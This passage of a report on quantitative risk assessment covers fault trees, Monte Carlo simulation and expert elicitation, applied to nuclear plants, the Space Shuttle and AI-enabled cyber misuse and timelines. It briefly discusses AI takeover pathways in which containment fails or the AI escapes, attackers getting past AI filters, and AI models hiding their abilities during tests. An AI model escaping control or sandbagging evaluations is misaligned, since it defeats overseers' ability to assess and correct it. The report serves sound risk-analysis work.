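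The study's analysis of that fire also wrongly treated the timing of a valve failure as random. The plant's last four pressure relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they had used up the compressed air in a tank they shared, but the team calculated a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just driven 250 miles on a full tank would have a fair chance of driving 500 miles on the next one.

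The reviewers disagreed about how much risk the missing sequences added. Some thought it was at most a small multiple of the published figure, but one member, von Hippel, doubted that any such analysis could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the accident record alone could establish. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* instead concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but it also found the error bars 13 times too narrow. Critics and defenders therefore agreed that the study was overconfident. The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary.

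In March 1979, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The trees had been useful for deciding which risks to worry about, even though nobody could vouch for the estimate of total risk.

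### Predictions against accidents

Siu and colleagues compare later calculations with the accident record. They use core damage, a broader category than core melt. The table also includes an estimate for the Fukushima plant from the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014).

| Source of the estimate | Accidents per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400, 1975 | About 5 |
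| Plant-by-plant studies in the US, mostly since 2008 | 0.4 to 10, average 5 |
| Owner's studies of Fukushima Daiichi before 2011, at full power | About 0.1 |
| US experience: one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years | About 30 (range 1 to 80) |
| World experience: six damaged reactors in 15,400 reactor-years | About 40 (range 20 to 70) |

The American record is consistent with the American calculations. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years was still 17 percent. The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with such a low rate. Even if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident, there were four accidents, compared with 0.8 expected at the American average. The probability of four or more at that rate would be under 1 percent.

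Siu and colleagues object that this kind of comparison treats all reactors as interchangeable, although they differ in design, location and regulation, and many have improved after accidents. This is a fair objection to using the world average for a particular American plant. It is a weaker defense of the method, because Fukushima's owner had also studied its own plant and obtained a much lower figure than the world average.

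Estimates for individual parts of the trees have been more accurate. Siu and colleagues report that estimated failure rates for components were generally consistent with later operating records. So were the estimates for four of the five types of safety system that the NRC checked, and the fifth had too little data for a proper comparison. Early analysts even overestimated the frequency of initiating events. If the estimates for the parts are roughly right but the total is still too low, missing paths and shared causes of failure are plausible explanations, though these comparisons cannot separate their effects from those of differences between plants.

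The risk studies by Fukushima's owner covered only events that began inside the plant, so no branch started with an earthquake or tsunami. They considered a loss of electrical power but assumed that the affected reactor could borrow power from its neighbour. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami left three neighbouring reactors unable to do this. More precise failure rates for pumps and valves would not have changed the estimate much, because they would not have corrected the omission of external events or the assumption about borrowed power.

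Nuclear analysts have usually added missing branches after an accident or a study drew attention to them. They developed detailed fire models after the Browns Ferry fire, and they paid more attention to accidents during shutdown after a French study in 1990 found that these could sometimes be as likely as accidents at full power.

The gap between early and late estimates was wider for the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost a Shuttle on two of its 135 flights. When it later recalculated the risk of past missions using what it had since learned, it got roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones.

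The managers' figure did not come from a fault tree, so it is poor evidence against the method. The engineers' figure is more interesting because they knew the hardware well and still underestimated the early risk by a factor of about ten, partly because they did not know about some paths to disaster. For example, engineers did not understand how badly loose insulating foam could damage a wing until it destroyed Columbia in 2003.

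### Trees for AI

The most ambitious fault tree for AI covers an event with no record at all. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) consider an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions have to hold together:

- such a self-improving rise to superintelligence is possible;
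- people build an AI that can begin it;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Further branches break down some of these conditions. Containment fails, for example, if developers don't try to contain the AI or if it escapes. The tree also shows where measures such as review boards for risky research could make a particular event less likely. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

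The six conditions would be easy to misuse. Giving each a probability of 0.5 and multiplying would produce a reassuring 1.6 percent, while 0.8 for each would produce 26 percent. Multiplying also assumes that the conditions are independent, unless each probability takes the earlier conditions into account. Containment and deterrence, for example, could both fail because the AI is far more capable than its makers expected.

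Barrett and Baum deal with structural uncertainty more openly than most. Where they do not know how safety measures combine, they draw a gate labeled "AND/OR?". One such gate joins four measures that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself. Suppose each measure has a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a probability of 6 percent. If all four are necessary, the probability that safety fails is 94 percent. Better estimates of how often each measure fails would not show which version of the tree is right. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version, but if an analyst thinks the two are equally likely, the combined estimate is 50 percent, which hides the most important disagreement, whether one working measure is enough or all four are necessary.

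Barrett and Baum's tree includes "other" branches for unidentified kinds of AI and causes of failure, much as Kaplan and Garrick proposed for unlisted scenarios. The tree is probably most valuable for showing what people disagree about.

A more basic objection is that researchers cannot yet divide a neural network into parts to put in a tree. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast AI models with a power grid, whose generators, transformers and breakers each have a failure rate that engineers can measure and combine. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error in their output, so an assessor may not recognise the failure.

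This objection rules out a fault tree of the inside of a neural network, at least for now. It is weaker against a tree that treats the whole model as one element among many. Each step in the running example is something an attacker has to accomplish, not a part of a neural network. Testers can measure how often people accomplish it with the model's help, subject to the same doubts as any other capability test. Such a tree still has no natural place for accidents in which every part works as intended.

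Gates are also limited to yes-or-no events. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that valves can leak instead of being open or closed, and that fires differ in size and duration. Similarly, an AI model may give an attacker half of a useful answer. Analysts can split partial success into several branches, but they must then estimate each one separately.

### What dynamic fault trees fix

Critics call fault trees static partly because their list of events is fixed. An ordinary fault tree also ignores the order and timing of those events.

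Engineers solved much of the timing problem decades ago. Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic fault trees in the early 1990s, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of diagrams for security analysis. They added new gates to the usual AND and OR:

- A priority-AND gate requires the events below it to happen in a set order.
- A spare gate represents a backup that takes over when the main part fails.
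- A functional dependency makes several parts fail as soon as a trigger event occurs.

The order of events can change the result considerably. Suppose thieves can steal data unnoticed only if they disable a monitor before they start copying. They disable the monitor and copy the data in 20 percent of attempts, but in half of those they disable the monitor too late. An AND gate puts the probability of unnoticed theft at 20 percent, while a priority-AND gate, which accounts for order, gives the correct 10 percent.

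The behavior of a spare gate depends on how the backup can fail before it is used. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) distinguishes a cold spare, which cannot fail until it is in use, from a hot spare, which fails at the same rate whether or not it is in use. A warm spare fails at one rate while waiting and another while in use. Ordinary fault trees cannot represent cold spares faithfully, as *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) notes for cars that must keep driving safely after a fault.

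The same distinction could apply to AI safeguards. Suppose attackers need an average of one month to find a way past a filter, with the same chance of success at every moment. If a developer runs two filters and attackers work on both at once, they have a 40 percent chance of beating both within a month. If the developer keeps the second filter offline until attackers beat the first, they cannot practise on it beforehand, and the chance drops to 26 percent. A tree without timing cannot show this advantage. The calculation assumes that beating the first filter teaches attackers nothing about the second.

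In 2009, Khand adapted several of these gates for attack trees, which resemble fault trees but have an attacker's goal as the top event. The gates make the calculation harder because the analyst has to follow the order of events as well as their combinations. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) presents software that reduces the work by splitting a tree into modules and using a faster method for the parts where timing does not matter. Regulators have been slow to adopt time-dependent methods in general. As of 2016, Siu and colleagues knew of no regulatory decision at the NRC that had relied on dynamic risk assessment, which models how a plant and its operators behave over time.

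Dynamic trees do not solve the problem of missing events. *BDDs Strike Back* defines a tree over a given set of nodes, and every gate connects members of that set. In the running example, a priority-AND gate would require the three steps to happen in order, but the probabilities already assume that order, so the answer would still be 0.06, even after the bypass appeared. An analyst who knew about the bypass could add it to either kind of tree within minutes, but somebody would first have to look for it, for instance by giving testers the new model and the attacker's goal but not the list of steps.

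## Monte Carlo simulation

The fault trees and event trees above use a single number for each step. An analyst who thinks the third step could succeed anywhere between 10 and 50 percent of the time has to choose one value, and the result doesn't show that uncertainty. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution instead. A computer then draws a random value for each input and calculates the result, repeating this thousands of times to produce a range of results.

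### The algorithm

A simulation needs a formula, which can come from a tree. For the running example it is:

annual loss = attempts × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × loss per success

The procedure is then short:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Put the values into the formula and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
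5. Calculate the mean of the results and the share of them above any level that matters.

Suppose the analyst is sure about the 200 attempts and the $2 million per success, but not about the success probabilities of the three steps. The first is either 0.3 or 0.7, the second 0.2 or 0.6, and the third 0.1 or 0.5, with both values equally likely for each step. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. For each step, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the lower value if it is below 0.5, and the higher value otherwise. Random numbers of 0.62, 0.18 and 0.91 would give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, so an attempt would succeed with probability 0.07 and the expected loss would be $28 million a year.

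After enough draws, the mean settles at $24 million, the same figure as before. The simulation also shows that the expected loss is $84 million in one in eight draws, a result the single-number calculation could not give.

Each of these results is the expected loss for one set of probabilities, and the actual loss in any year will differ from it by chance. Even if the analyst knew the success rate was exactly 0.06, 200 attempts would produce between 7 and 18 successes in about nine years out of ten, for a loss of $14 million to $36 million. To include this variation, the analyst adds an inner loop that simulates the 200 attempts for every set of probabilities. Without the inner loop, the spread of results shows the analyst's uncertainty about the average annual loss, but not how large the loss could be in a single year.

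### What more runs can fix

Because the draws are random, two simulations of the same model give slightly different answers. The typical size of this sampling error in the mean is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the results and N is the number of runs. In the example, s is about $25 million, so the error is about $0.8 million with 1,000 runs and $0.08 million with 100,000.

This error limits how small a change the method can detect. If the average probability of the third step rose from 0.3 to 0.31, the expected loss would rise by $0.8 million. The error could easily hide that increase with 1,000 runs, but 100,000 runs would be enough to detect it. The effect of the new model's release is much easier to detect. If the third step now succeeds with probability 0.4 or 0.8, and each success costs $4 million, the mean rises from $24 million to $96 million.

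Simulating rare catastrophes takes many more runs. If a disaster occurs in one draw out of a million, a simulation with a million runs has a 37 percent chance of never producing it. Estimating its probability to within about 10 percent takes around 100 million runs. This is feasible when the model is a short formula, and analysts with slower models can use sampling methods that concentrate on the extreme cases.

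More runs do not reduce parameter uncertainty, because every run samples its inputs from distributions based on the analyst's beliefs. They do not reduce structural uncertainty either, so the bypass missing from the fault tree example would still be missing after any number of runs.

### When the unknowns move together

The calculation above drew the probability of each step independently. That is a strong assumption about AI, since a single ability, such as planning, could help attackers with all three steps. The analyst would then be unsure about that one ability rather than three separate steps, and the three probabilities would be either all low or all high.

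The analyst's uncertainties about the step probabilities are correlated. This is different from dependence between the steps within an attempt, which the example already handles by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Success per attempt | Expected loss a year | Chance if independent | Chance if one ability drives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
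| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.210 | $84 million | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.090 | $36 million | 1 in 8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.070 | $28 million | 1 in 8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.042 | $16.8 million | 1 in 8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.030 | $12 million | 1 in 8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.018 | $7.2 million | 1 in 8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.014 | $5.6 million | 1 in 8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 | $2.4 million | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |

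If the steps vary independently, the success rate averages 0.06 and has a 1 in 8 chance of exceeding 0.2. If they rise and fall together because they depend on one ability, the average is 0.108 and the chance is 1 in 2. The expected loss rises from $24 million to $43 million a year, although the range for each step is the same. After the release, the corresponding figures are $96 million and $144 million.

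A simulation with 100,000 independent draws would give an expected loss of $24 million, with a sampling error of less than $0.1 million. If the steps move together, that estimate is $19 million too low, despite its precision. The truth is probably between the two cases, and an analyst who thinks them equally likely should expect a loss of about $34 million.

Assuming independence can also make the total look too certain when a model adds up risks. Suppose an analyst lists six routes by which people could lose control of an advanced AI system. The analyst gives each route's probability a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value of 2 percent and falls in a straight line to zero at 1 and 3 percent. If the routes do not overlap, the total probability averages 12 percent.

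When the draws are independent, high values for some routes cancel low values for others, and 90 percent of the totals fall between 10.4 and 13.6 percent. If all six routes depend on the same unknown, such as whether safety training works at all, that interval widens to between 7.9 and 16.1 percent. The narrower interval reflects the model's internal consistency and is not evidence that anyone knows the risk to within a few percentage points, since it would be just as narrow if the analyst had overlooked a seventh route.

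### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most detailed use of Monte Carlo simulation for AI misuse so far comes from SaferAI. Murray and colleagues describe six steps: choosing the scenarios, breaking each one down into the four quantities introduced earlier (actors, attempts, step success and damage), estimating what each quantity would be without AI, picking a benchmark for each, estimating how each changes as AI models solve harder benchmark tasks, and combining the estimates by simulation.

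*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, covers nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to spying by the most capable states. These were narrowed down from 560 possible combinations of the listed kinds of attacker, target and attack. An attack can have up to 14 kinds of step, and every step in a model has to succeed. Where attackers have several ways to complete a step, the model specifies whether they can try them all or must commit to one. If two independent methods each work half the time, an attacker who can try both completes the step 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one who has to choose.

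Human experts, or language models standing in for them, provided a best guess and a range for each input that AI was likely to change. The team then fitted a distribution to every answer. For probabilities it used the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, it used the PERT distribution, whose mean depends on the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

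mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely damage is $2 million and the range runs from $0.5 million to $20 million, the mean is $4.75 million. An analyst who entered only the $2 million figure would underestimate the expected damage by more than half.

Each run of SaferAI's simulation uses one randomly chosen expert's answers for all the inputs, which preserves some of the dependence between the inputs. Suppose one expert gives the three low values in the running example and another gives the three high ones. Drawing one expert per run produces a mean success rate of 0.108, whereas drawing a new expert for every step produces 0.06. Drawing one expert per run is clearly better here, because neither expert believes in a mixture of high and low values. It does not capture dependence between a single expert's uncertainties about different inputs, though the team reduces this problem by having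 experts assume a particular level of AI capability.

The team ran the risk models for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. In seven of the nine scenarios, the existing systems increased the expected annual loss above its level for attacks without AI help. The largest increase was for phishing. The hypothetical system increased losses further, and it is probably the better guide to late 2026 because AI systems have improved so quickly since October 2025.

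The team included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so most were likely to show an increase from the start. Finding increases in seven of the nine scenarios therefore does not mean that AI increases the damage from most kinds of cyberattack.

None of the four quantities explains most of the increase across the scenarios. The team compares the quantities' contributions using logarithms, because the quantities multiply. In the running example, the third step and the damage each double, so by the same calculation each accounts for half of the fourfold rise. Attempts per attacker are never the main cause of the change in SaferAI's models. These estimates came from language models, and the accompanying rationales were that more attempts would raise the risk of police detection and that attackers would lack the infrastructure to carry them out.

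The two exceptions are state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected loss falls. One explanation is that existing AI tools hinder skilled attackers more than they help them. The team also attributes the drop to the shape of the distributions. For some inputs, the language models gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI estimates. This can lower the mean, and a reader could easily mistake the drop for a finding about AI. In the damage example, changing the range to between $1 million and $3 million lowers the mean from $4.75 million to $2 million, even though the best guess stays at $2 million.

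The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. It considers relative comparisons more useful, for instance when defenders choose which attacks to prepare for first. That is reasonable when the same error affects both sides of a comparison and cancels out. The two exceptions show that errors do not always cancel, so the rankings also need checking.

Murray and colleagues are open about several simplifications, and most of them probably make the estimates too low:

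- **Unlisted routes.** The models give no probability to routes that nobody has included. If such routes gave each attempt in the running example an extra 2 percent chance of success, the expected loss would rise from $24 million to about $32 million.
- **Attackers and success.** Better odds should attract more attackers, but the models do not connect the two. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 attempts a year, with a success rate of either 0.03 or 0.09. The expected loss is $24 million if the two vary independently and $30 million if they rise and fall together.
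- **Hidden abilities.** If AI models conceal what they can do during tests, the estimates for all nine scenarios will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues think that the probability of such underestimation would outweigh every other input.
- **Extreme losses.** The experts give ranges for average damage, and it is hard to judge intuitively how much a rare disaster adds to an average.

The last of these can be a large omission. Suppose 999 successes in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $2 million, as in the running example. With 12 successes a year, a $1 billion loss happens about once in 83 years, so an expert who relied on recent experience would probably put the average at $1 million and miss half of the expected loss. The models also have no inner loop, so they show how uncertain the average loss is but not the chance of a very bad year.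 Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such tail risks separately.

### Does a simulation need historical data?

A Monte Carlo algorithm samples from a distribution in the same way whether it comes from a thousand incident reports or an expert's guess. Jackson and colleagues' objection that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data therefore does not apply to the algorithm itself. In *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, a 2024 course project, Gomez built a simulation from qualitative assessments of dangerous capabilities and protective measures.

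SaferAI's models use both kinds of input. Their no-AI estimates rely on records from roughly the last two or three years, supplemented by expert review, while the estimates of AI's effect come from experts or language models. Old records suit the no-AI estimates because they date from when few attackers used AI, but they can be out of date in other ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it.

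The objection is stronger when applied to checking a simulation's accuracy. Without a record of outcomes, nobody can tell whether its 90 percent intervals contain the true value 90 percent of the time. But a record helps only if the process behind it stays the same, and two series from 2026 show that the process can change suddenly.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

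If an analyst had simulated 2026 at the end of 2025, using the old rate with an error of 25 percent in either direction, every draw would have been between 0.017 and 0.028 a year, far below the rate that followed. A longer record from the earlier period might have convinced the analyst to narrow the range, which would have made the forecast worse.

The new rate may not last either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. If so, the acceleration is partly a one-time catch-up, and a simulation based on the 2026 rate would overestimate progress. The faster trend covers less than a year, so the data alone are not enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

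Two other measures of AI progress, both indices of general capability, have stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. An analyst predicting the third step in the running example would therefore have to decide which series to trust before drawing any numbers.

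The other series is closer to actual harm. Japan's privacy regulator received 1,256 reports of unauthorized access to personal data in fiscal 2025, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). In the first 16 days of October 2026 it received 830, compared with about 55 at the fiscal 2025 rate and about 160 at the rate in September, when there were 303 reports.

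Some of the difference could come from reports that share a cause. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies, each of which may have to file a report. If reports were independent and the September rate had continued, the 16-day total would have been between 137 and 187 with 95 percent probability. If every attack led to ten reports, the range would have been about 80 to 240. Even 240 is far below 830, so clustering of this size cannot explain the jump, and something about the process must have changed.

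Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but neither account gives a number, so the increase does not measure how much AI added. The reports also count only breaches that companies discovered, and the data exclude financial and telecommunications firms. Still, a company that had used last year's reports to estimate this October's would have been wrong by a factor of 15.

Analysts can include such a change in the simulation if they think of it beforehand. In the running example, they might assume a 25 percent chance that the number of attempts rises fivefold next year. The expected loss would then double from $24 million to $48 million. But records from before the change are little help in choosing the 25 percent or the factor of five.

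### When the growth curve determines the date

Some forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the shape of the curve analysts choose. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built a model to predict when AI will automate software engineering. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

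Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model originally relied on METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. They acknowledge two major weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether growth in the time horizon will accelerate, and different answers can lead to "vastly different predictions".

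A simplified example shows how much the assumed growth pattern matters. Suppose AI can now reliably complete tasks that take a person one hour, and the milestone requires tasks that take one working year, or 2,000 hours. The milestone is then about 11 doublings away. Every doubling takes the same time under exponential growth, while under superexponential growth each takes less time than the one before, in this example 10 percent less.

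| Growth of the time horizon | Months to one working year | Months to three working years | Months to 100 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 44 | 50 | 70 |
| Every doubling takes 5.5 months | 60 | 69 | 97 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10 percent less | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| First doubling takes 5.5 months, each later one 10 percent less | 38 | 40 | 46 |

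If the analyst is unsure whether the doubling time is now 4 or 5.5 months, the exponential curve puts the milestone 44 to 60 months away and the superexponential curve puts it 27 to 38 months away. These ranges do not overlap. Simulating only one curve would leave out the largest source of uncertainty. Giving each curve a 50 percent chance would include that uncertainty, but the median would then fall between 38 and 44 months, where neither curve places the milestone. In such a case, reporting both ranges is more informative than reporting one combined median.

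The superexponential curve also makes the other inputs, including data about current AI, matter much less, because the assumption that doublings keep getting faster largely determines the date. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, so even a threshold of a million working years arrives within that time. If today's AI could manage only one-minute tasks instead of one-hour tasks, the exponential curve would delay the one-year threshold by 24 months, but the superexponential curve would delay it by only 6.

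Changes to the ordinary inputs can also be large. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and had reduced the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Unlike the doubling time, which is supported by measurements, the required time horizon is mostly a judgment.

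Analysts can partly test the shape of the curve by hiding some of the data and checking which curve best predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures of AI capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. This result makes constant growth over the whole period harder to defend, but it does not show that growth will keep accelerating through another 11 doublings, since all the hidden data come from the past.

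The measurements may also describe the wrong kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the original *AI 2027* scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's task lengths are 111 times those at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. A factor of 111 is nearly 7 doublings, or about 27 months of progress at one doubling every 4 months. Naam also finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implies. Widening the range for the doubling time would not correct this mismatch, because the simulation would still be based on benchmark tasks instead of real work.

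The forecasters had already started looking for alternatives. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two measures, revenue and coding uplift, which is the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. They prefer coding uplift, and extrapolate from how long the uplift minus 1 takes to double. An uplift of 1.5 therefore counts as 0.5, and one doubling raises the uplift to 2. Their forecast dates moved only slightly, and they felt somewhat more confident.

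Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

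This revision does not depend on the task lengths that Naam criticises, but its main input is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3. On the scale that Lifland and colleagues use for coding uplift, that range runs from 0.3 to 2, which is 2.7 doublings. If each doubling took six months, uncertainty about where AI stands today would shift the forecast by 16 months, not counting any uncertainty about the curve.

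The forecasters have returned to roughly the date in their original scenario, but with different evidence. If AI reaches the milestone in 2027, that will not show that the original growth curve was right, because several curves can predict the same date.

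## Expert estimates in place of historical data, and how to check them

Many inputs to the simulations and forecasts above are judgements, because there are no records yet of what attackers achieve with a newly released AI model. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining these judgements from people, or from language models standing in for them. The classic version is the Delphi survey, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. It runs over several rounds, and between rounds a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the reasons for them.

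Collecting expert estimates is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study usually takes three to four months. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

SaferAI uses a variant called the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. As *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes it, the procedure runs as follows:

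1. Each expert studies the evidence alone and gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They also write down their reasons.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator.
3. Each expert privately gives a second and final set of numbers.
4. The analyst combines the final answers mathematically.

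The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. The fourth number, each expert's confidence in their range, affects how wide the distribution in the simulation should be. Two experts might both say that the third step in the running example succeeds between 20 and 50 percent of the time, but if one is 60 percent confident in that range and the other is 90 percent confident, the first expert's estimate needs a much wider distribution.

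### From a benchmark score to a probability

For a new AI model, experts usually base their estimates on a benchmark score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware against a large company. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that lists the fastest human team's time for each.

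The organisers told the experts that the group succeeds 25 percent of the time without AI. They then presented five puzzles, from easy to hard. For each puzzle, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The experts worked in two separate teams and had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion. The table gives the averages of their final answers for the first four puzzles.

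| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

An analyst turns a score into a probability by finding the hardest puzzle a new model can solve and reading off the experts' estimate for that puzzle. For a puzzle that took the fastest humans three hours, a straight line between the last two rows gives 48 percent for Group A and 31 percent for Group B. Murray and colleagues instead fitted a Bayesian curve to both groups' answers, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed. They report 30 to 35 percent for the AI models of the time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve all the puzzles.

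The groups disagreed about how much a model that solves the puzzles would help criminals develop malware, and more precise benchmark scores would not settle the disagreement. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B saw the puzzles as isolated exercises, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. If the third step of the running example rose in the same proportion as the estimates in the last row, the expected loss would rise from $24 million a year to $56 million using Group A's estimates, or to $32 million using Group B's.

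The individual answers also show that some of the agreement seen after a discussion can come from the discussion itself. For the 244-minute puzzle, the first estimates in Group A were 40, 55 and 60 percent, and the final ones were 55, 60 and 60. In Group B, 32 and 35 percent became 33 and 33. The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. An analyst who had run only one group would have seen nearly unanimous estimates and probably concluded that the uncertainty was small.

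Discussion was clearly useful for the easiest puzzle. One expert first estimated a 75 percent chance of success, far above everyone else, then lowered the estimate to 30 percent. The average fell from 35 to 28 percent, mostly because of that change.

Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues dropped two of them for misreading what was asked, so the estimates for the harder puzzles rest on five people. Some participants felt pushed to raise their answers each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. They also wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were, and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. An organiser can settle these questions in advance, but not the dispute between the groups. To help resolve that dispute, Murray and colleagues recommend measuring attack steps more directly, for example in trials that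 compare people working with and without AI.

### Nine experts and a ransomware model

For a later, larger study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, but only nine agreed to take part. They estimated the inputs for a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The model had ten inputs and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates and then revise them after an online workshop. To limit the work, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time.

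The experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than on probabilities. The spread in quantity estimates also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while the spread in probabilities stayed about the same. This may reflect real doubt about what very capable models would do, but some of the difference could come from the scale alone, because a probability can't go above 1 and a number of attackers has no such limit.

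The team also checked whether experts who were further from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between individual experts. For some experts, then, stated confidence was a poor guide to how far they were from the others. This doesn't prove overconfidence, since a lone expert with a narrow range could be right. Other answers are harder to defend. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was three times lower than their figure without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of capability.

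### Language models as experts

SaferAI needed nine experts and weeks of work to estimate AI's effect in its ransomware model, one of its nine risk models. For the other eight, the team used estimates from language models. It prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented security specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. Only the ransomware model has both kinds of estimate.

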